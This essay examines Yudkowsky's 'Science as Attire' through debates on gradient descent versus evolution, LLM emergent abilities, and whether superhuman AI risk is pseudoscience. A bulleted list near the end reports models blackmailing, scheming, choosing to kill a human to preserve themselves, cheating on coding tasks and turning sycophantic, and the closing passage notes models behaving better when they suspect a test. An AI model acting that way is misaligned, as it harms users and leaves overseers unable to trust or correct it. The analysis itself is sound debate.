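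Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, whether it can vary them, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. Their list is close to Yudkowsky's, but answering each item with only yes or no would repeat Metzger's mistake of ignoring quantities. They also want developers to keep lineage records, which could show how faithfully traits persist and which variants leave more copies.

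### Natural selection and gradient descent

Yudkowsky himself uses evolution to discuss modern AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares compare natural selection with gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use condoms. They argue that training an AI to behave as we want will likewise leave it with preferences we did not intend and could not have predicted.

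Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. They find human learning a closer parallel than evolution. We can predict fairly reliably that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will come to think so too.

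The objection weakens the analogy considerably. Ordinary training also has no population of competing networks, so the selection term in Price's equation would be zero and all the change would come from the difference between one version and the next. Still, being able to adjust every parameter does not guarantee the intended result. Gradient descent corrects errors on the training examples, and two networks that behave identically on those examples may behave differently elsewhere. The child in the example might condemn interest but see nothing wrong with a loan that carries a large fee.

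A Less Wrong post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, suggests that training for a particular task resembles breeding more than selection in the wild. The breeding analogy is better because a breeder has a purpose and can change course when the results are bad. But breeders can only select based on the results they see, so the analogy doesn't remove the worry about behaviour that appears only in new situations.

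### "Emergence" without a model

*Science as Attire* doesn't discuss emergence, but Yudkowsky did three days later in *The Futility of Emergence*, where he again complains about ideas dressed up in the "literary genre" of science. People usually call a phenomenon emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. Yudkowsky objects that this is true of everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent is about as informative as saying "It's not a quark!"

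Yudkowsky objects to "emergence" as an explanation in its own right, but he accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows. For example, general relativity specifies how gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" feels satisfied but can't predict anything new about minds. His test is to delete the word and see whether the meaning changes. "Arithmetic is an emergent ability of large neural networks" becomes "Arithmetic is an ability of large neural networks", with no obvious loss of meaning.

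Defenders of the word "emergence" reply that it excludes central design. If the shape of a flock is emergent, no bird is directing the others, and we should be able to remove any one bird without destroying the flock. Deleting the word would lose this prediction. Other defenders distinguish weak from strong emergence, as the philosopher David Chalmers did in 2006. A weakly emergent property is surprising but follows in principle from the facts about the parts, while a strongly emergent property does not follow even in principle. Deriving a property from the facts about the parts would therefore refute the claim that it is strongly emergent.

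The counter-reply is that each defender gives "emergence" a different meaning. The behaviour of a leaderless flock may be fully deducible from the behaviour of its birds, so the flock can be emergent in one sense without being strongly emergent. A listener who hears only the word has to guess which claim the speaker is making. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, value the concept highly but acknowledge that it has no single accepted definition. The word is therefore informative only once the speaker has defined it.

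### Emergent abilities of language models

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This definition passes the deletion test, because smooth, predictable improvement would count against calling an ability emergent. A standard example is three-digit addition, which a model with 6 billion parameters got right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

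In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps come from the choice of metric. The addition scores can illustrate this. Suppose every answer has four digits, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then that probability to the fourth power, so we can find the per-digit probability by taking the fourth root of the score.

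| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

For each doubling in size, accuracy on whole answers rises about three times as fast between the two larger models as between the two smaller ones, while accuracy per digit rises only a little over half as fast. Real errors are not independent, since a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, but the example shows how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Other researchers have questioned how many of the reported jumps this explains. This explanation also matters less to users, who need the whole sum to be right.

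Krakauer and colleagues treat a shorter description of a system as the minimum sign of emergence. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. In a language model, researchers would need to find a compact structure inside the network that produces the ability and lets them predict behaviour without tracking every parameter. Krakauer and colleagues think a sudden jump in scores is the wrong thing to look for, because a computer program may also start working all at once when someone writes its last missing piece, and nobody would call that emergence. They are also wary of calling a language model's abilities emergent because training shapes every parameter, so it may in effect have programmed the abilities in.

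Their best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside it. They tested this claim about mechanism by altering the representation, and reported that the network's predicted moves changed to match. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the causal evidence weak, and cite a later study that found many rules of thumb rather than the compact model the original work had suggested. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's work on another kind of neural network, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed qualitatively just as the error peaked before falling again.

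In 2025 Leonardo Berti and colleagues surveyed about a hundred papers on emergent abilities, most of which used "emergence" to mean that abilities appear abruptly as models or their training data grow. The word is a reasonable name for that pattern in test scores. It becomes a password when someone offers it as the reason a large model can add, because we can't use it to predict which ability will appear next or how large a model will need to be.

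## Calling superhuman AI pseudoscience or science fiction

### A claim that doesn't look like science

Near the end of *Science as Attire*, Yudkowsky describes people who are willing to discuss an AI that is less intelligent than a human, or even slightly more intelligent, but who call strongly superhuman AI "pseudoscience". He says they have no theory of intelligence from which they could calculate an upper limit. Instead, an AI that runs a small company reminds them of *Wired* magazine, while a far more capable one reminds them of apocalyptic literature. They reject the idea because it doesn't sound scientific, which is the reverse of the mistake he criticises in his discussion of evolution, where people accept a claim because it does.

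Yudkowsky asks too much of people who dismiss superhuman AI when he complains that they can't name a law that prohibits it. No known law prohibits a company with a billion employees, but it is still reasonable to doubt that we will see one. A doubter needs only a reason to think superhuman AI is unlikely. But "pseudoscience" is a stronger charge than "unlikely", and anyone who makes it should be able to say what is wrong with the reasoning.

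Stuart, the commenter who had defended taking science on trust, gave a reason for drawing the line at superhuman AI. He argued that human-level intelligence is possible because humans exist, and that an AI slightly better than a human should be possible too, because we can improve human intelligence a little. But for super-AIs, he wrote, "nothing exists in the world to show that they are possible". Another reader replied that a machine's extra processing power would be enough, and that anyone who grants near-human AI should find super-AI trivial.

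Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to a commenter called Gray Area, whom he praised for objecting "from within a model". He wrote that physics alone allows a brain at least a million times as fast as ours, and at a million times our speed, a year's thinking would take about 32 seconds. He conceded that without a specific theory of cognition, nobody can disprove a "magical upper bound" just above human intelligence. But he saw no reason to expect one, since evolution doesn't build optimal systems, and it got from the ancestor we share with chimps to humans with a threefold increase in brain size.

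The argument from speed is the better one because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, though a month-long experiment would still take a fast brain a month. The threefold increase in brain size shows that a larger brain once helped a great deal, but not how long further increases would keep helping.

### People in robes

The best defence of judging such ideas by appearance is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb and published on Idle Words. Cegłowski agrees that no physical law stops intelligence at the human level. He remarks that a cheetah might once have looked like the fastest thing possible, and then people built motorcycles. He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had claimed that an AI able to improve itself could rapidly escape human control.

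Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's conversation, you find their case irrefutable. If you take the inside view and judge the arguments on their merits, you should join them. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and you shut the door. Cegłowski takes his reason for trusting the outside view from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and believed each in turn. The histories contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was very weak evidence that a claim was true.

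If a good advocate persuades a listener of a strange claim, that is only weak evidence that the claim is true, and how weak depends on the listener. Suppose one in a thousand such claims is true, and the advocate can persuade the listener of 90% of the true ones.

| False claims that also persuade the listener | Chance that a claim is true, given that it persuaded the listener |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 889 |
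| 10% | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 47% |

Cegłowski places himself near the top of this table. He used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a radio show about fringe theories, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. Someone so easily persuaded should ignore the robed visitors, however convincing they sound.

The rule fails when the listener, or somebody the listener trusts, can check the argument. In Cegłowski's own opening example, someone asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea was apocalyptic, but physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our understanding of the mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth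 century. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about superintelligence, including predictions that it will be harmless.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply from Yudkowsky's own institute, maintains that an argument is useful only if it works better against false claims than against true ones. You can call a man a clown whether he says that 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, but you can derive 0 = 1 only from the second sum. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis would have lost. Someone who relies on the outside view will miss everything that happens for the first time, which is tolerable when experiments carry little risk but may be fatal when they carry a lot.

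MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person, but says it hardly matters once you have heard their arguments. This is true for listeners at the bottom of the table. For those at the top, it assumes they can tell a good argument from a bad one, which Cegłowski denies. Those listeners would do better to ask who else finds the argument convincing. MIRI answers this by listing prominent AI researchers who take the problem seriously, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The outside view is therefore inconclusive, because the idea of superhuman AI resembles a UFO cult's prophecy in some ways and a warning from specialists in others. We have to look at the content of the idea to decide which resemblance matters.

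Cegłowski does address the content for about half of the talk. He says that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant AI without a body might also struggle to get people to do what it wants. MIRI answers that the AI could hire someone to fetch the cat, and that people, unlike cats, respond to words and money. Cegłowski also observes that AI was advancing because researchers trained fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks contain no part an AI could keep adjusting to improve itself.

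That last argument is only partly right. He was right about the data, which later produced today's language models. But an AI could improve its successors without having a special part to adjust. MIRI's example is an AI that finds a quicker way to do the arithmetic in neural networks, which would speed up any network that used it. We can at least argue about whether that would work, but nothing an AI does could count for or against Cegłowski's other description of superintelligence, the "nerd Apocalypse". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again in June, including the cat and the "nerd Apocalypse".

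### Cults and bad novels

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, went further than Cegłowski and called concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult. He copied Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that society is about to be transformed, and inserted AI doom in brackets at each step. The description fits his own essay nearly as well. He expects every child to have an infinitely patient AI tutor, and writes that if AI replaced all human labour the result would be "a straight spiral up to a material utopia". A description that fits both the pessimist and the optimist can't be used to decide which of them is wrong. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but still objected that shouting about cults is no response to the question.

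Andreessen argues that AI is code, not a living thing shaped by evolution, so it has no goals and will not acquire any, "any more than your toaster will". But a chess program isn't alive either, and it reliably steers towards checkmate and can beat a person whether or not we call checkmate its goal.

He also asks what would falsify the hypothesis, and how we would know if we were entering a danger zone. Yudkowsky could hardly object, since he puts the same questions to people who say "because of evolution". The second question now has a partial answer, because testers measure what models can do, for example whether they can break into a simulated computer network. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not whether it would use that ability against its developers.

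The comparisons returned in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the *Spectator*, called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor analysis. The sci-fi label is partly accurate, since one of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable that sets out to kill off humanity. Ball complains that in story after story a sceptic scoffs at the wiser, alarmed character and then dies horribly. He also says that the book never explains why safeguards would inevitably fail, an objection that doesn't depend on the book's use of fiction.

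Gareth Watkins, in his 2025 *New Statesman* article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, comes closest to the people Yudkowsky described in 2007. He traces the book to a fear of death, which he connects with the loss of Yudkowsky's brother in 2004, and he borrows the critic Frank Kermode's idea that people invent apocalypses to give history the shape of a story. This may be a good account of why Yudkowsky writes, but fear of death has also motivated a good deal of medicine, and we don't judge a vaccine by that motive. Watkins admits that he can't tell whether AI will one day kill us all. He still thinks that treating Yudkowsky as a serious person harms everyone, which is hard to justify if Yudkowsky might be right.

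Other reviewers criticized the book's reasoning. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, writes that some of its examples don't quite make sense and that it never fully explains some of its premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but says Yudkowsky and Soares should have spelled out and defended their other assumptions.

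Popular critics of superhuman AI do more than point out its resemblance to pseudoscience or science fiction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three common arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human weakness, and that people will have chances to intervene before AI becomes too powerful. Talk of a real danger can still be distracting, so the first argument is little evidence of the size of the risk. But if people will have repeated chances to intervene, the risk is much smaller.

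### Does the book rule anything out?

Barnett and colleagues, who also attacked the book's analogy between evolution and gradient descent, rely heavily on those chances to intervene. They founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their main charge is that Yudkowsky's theory fits whatever happens, which is the same charge he makes against people who say "because of evolution".

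They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence first, which they agree would be unreasonable. But a theory of how present training methods shape an AI's motives ought to say something about present AIs. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They found almost no empirical research in the book's main chapter on the subject, which contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. The nearest thing to evidence was a list in the online appendix:

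- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

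Yudkowsky and Soares say that we should expect this behaviour if AIs have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was human, and that such behaviour is rare. Each side compares its explanation with a convenient alternative. Blackmail would be surprising if niceness were easy, but it is about equally likely from an AI with alien drives and from one with bad human drives. The list is therefore evidence against easy niceness, but it provides very little evidence about whether the drives are alien. One reader of the essay doubted that this distinction mattered much, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

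Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had discounted such evidence because developers repeatedly train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by that logic, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

Giving bad behaviour more weight than good can be consistent. Suppose an AI with dangerous motives would behave well in 98% of conversations, and a safe one in 99.9%. A single bad conversation then multiplies the odds of dangerous motives by 20, while a good one lowers them by only 2%. But a hundred good conversations, if they were independent, would cut the odds to about a seventh. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this conclusion only by saying that the conversations are not independent, because training has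 taught the models to be friendly in all the usual situations. That may well be true, but it would be more convincing if they said in advance which unusual situations should expose the difference.

Their theory rules out a superintelligence built by present methods that leaves humanity alive. Nobody can check this until it is too late to be useful, because if they are right, everyone will be dead. They think that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to resist, and that the ideas must then work the first time on one that is strong enough to resist. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the break will be so sharp. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix faults. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which models became far more obedient.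 But we should see a steady record of successful repairs whether or not a sharp break is coming, so the record doesn't show which side is right.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book belongs to a different genre from science, closer to theology. By this they mean that it makes untestable claims about ideal, all-powerful beings, and that it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning and on parables instead of precise definitions. These are faults of method, and readers can check the book for them. But Barnett and colleagues also count its "eschatological conclusion" against it. That is judging by genre, because a forecast isn't less scientific for predicting that everyone will die.

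Some readers defended the book's method. One wrote that the worrying behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to correct, until systems are very capable, so the argument has to be a logical one. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a later AI might think of it too. This seems right, and engineers reason in the same way about bridges they haven't built. But engineers start from laws that many other bridges have confirmed, while the corresponding laws for AI motives are in dispute.

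Another reader questioned how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for predicting the failures that have appeared. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. So before Yudkowsky had written anything about friendly AI, AI researchers knew that a system may follow its instructions literally without doing what its designers intended.

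### Less Wrong's own badges

One of the first replies to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum was a single sentence saying that Yudkowsky's Sequences had, "unsurprisingly", anticipated this insistence on empirical evidence, with a link to a Less Wrong page on "logical rudeness". When someone asked which other kind of evidence the critics had neglected, the commenter quoted the critics' requests for empirical research but named no other kind. A different reader supplied the argument about deceiving trainers. The commenter may have meant the link as a convenient reference, but "unsurprisingly" is addressed to people who already admire Yudkowsky.

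Cegłowski makes a broader version of this charge on Idle Words. He says that AI-risk enthusiasts give more credit to more outlandish ideas, because these show the courage to follow an argument to the end. MIRI answers that Bostrom's careful work has attracted more research interest than the futurist Ray Kurzweil's wilder claims. That is some evidence against Cegłowski's charge, though it concerns researchers and not the wider circle of enthusiasts.

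Yudkowsky tested the word "emergence" by deleting it to see whether anything was lost, and the same test works on his own side's vocabulary. MIRI's reply has the sentence "As a Bayesian, I agree that we should update on surface-level evidence", which makes the same claim without its first three words. The reply also says that argument "screens off" evidence from authority, and this phrase does add meaning. It means that once you know the arguments, learning who made them should not change your estimate. We have seen that this fails for listeners who can't judge the arguments. Jargon of this sort can be attire when one speaker uses it and still express a precise claim when another does.

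A bet is harder to use as a group badge. In the same discussion, a sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences. Ordinary bets don't suit people who expect a catastrophe, because they couldn't spend their winnings if they were right, so the two sides discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately. If the world was still in order at the end of 2034, the borrower would repay $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks. The borrower would profit on average only if the chance of never having to repay was above 50%, so someone who put the risk at 20% would have good reason to refuse. The would-be borrower was interested but asked for a month or two to think about the numbers.

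### What AI's record settles

Stuart's claim that nothing in the world shows superhuman AI to be possible was already untrue of chess in 2007, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion ten years earlier. He presumably meant more general intelligence, but later evidence has weakened that claim too. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rather than programs built for a single game, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

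Anyone who dismissed such abilities in 2007 because they sounded like science fiction was wrong. It doesn't follow that one system will soon surpass people at everything, since the results of much other work are harder to check than a mathematical answer.

Solved problems also can't show what an AI would do with more power, which is what Barnett and colleagues dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares. Evidence about behaviour is more relevant but hard to interpret. Steady improvement in safety tests from one model to the next would be the kind of repair Barnett and colleagues expect. But models sometimes write during a test that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it identifies a probable test, its results overstate how safe it will be in ordinary use.
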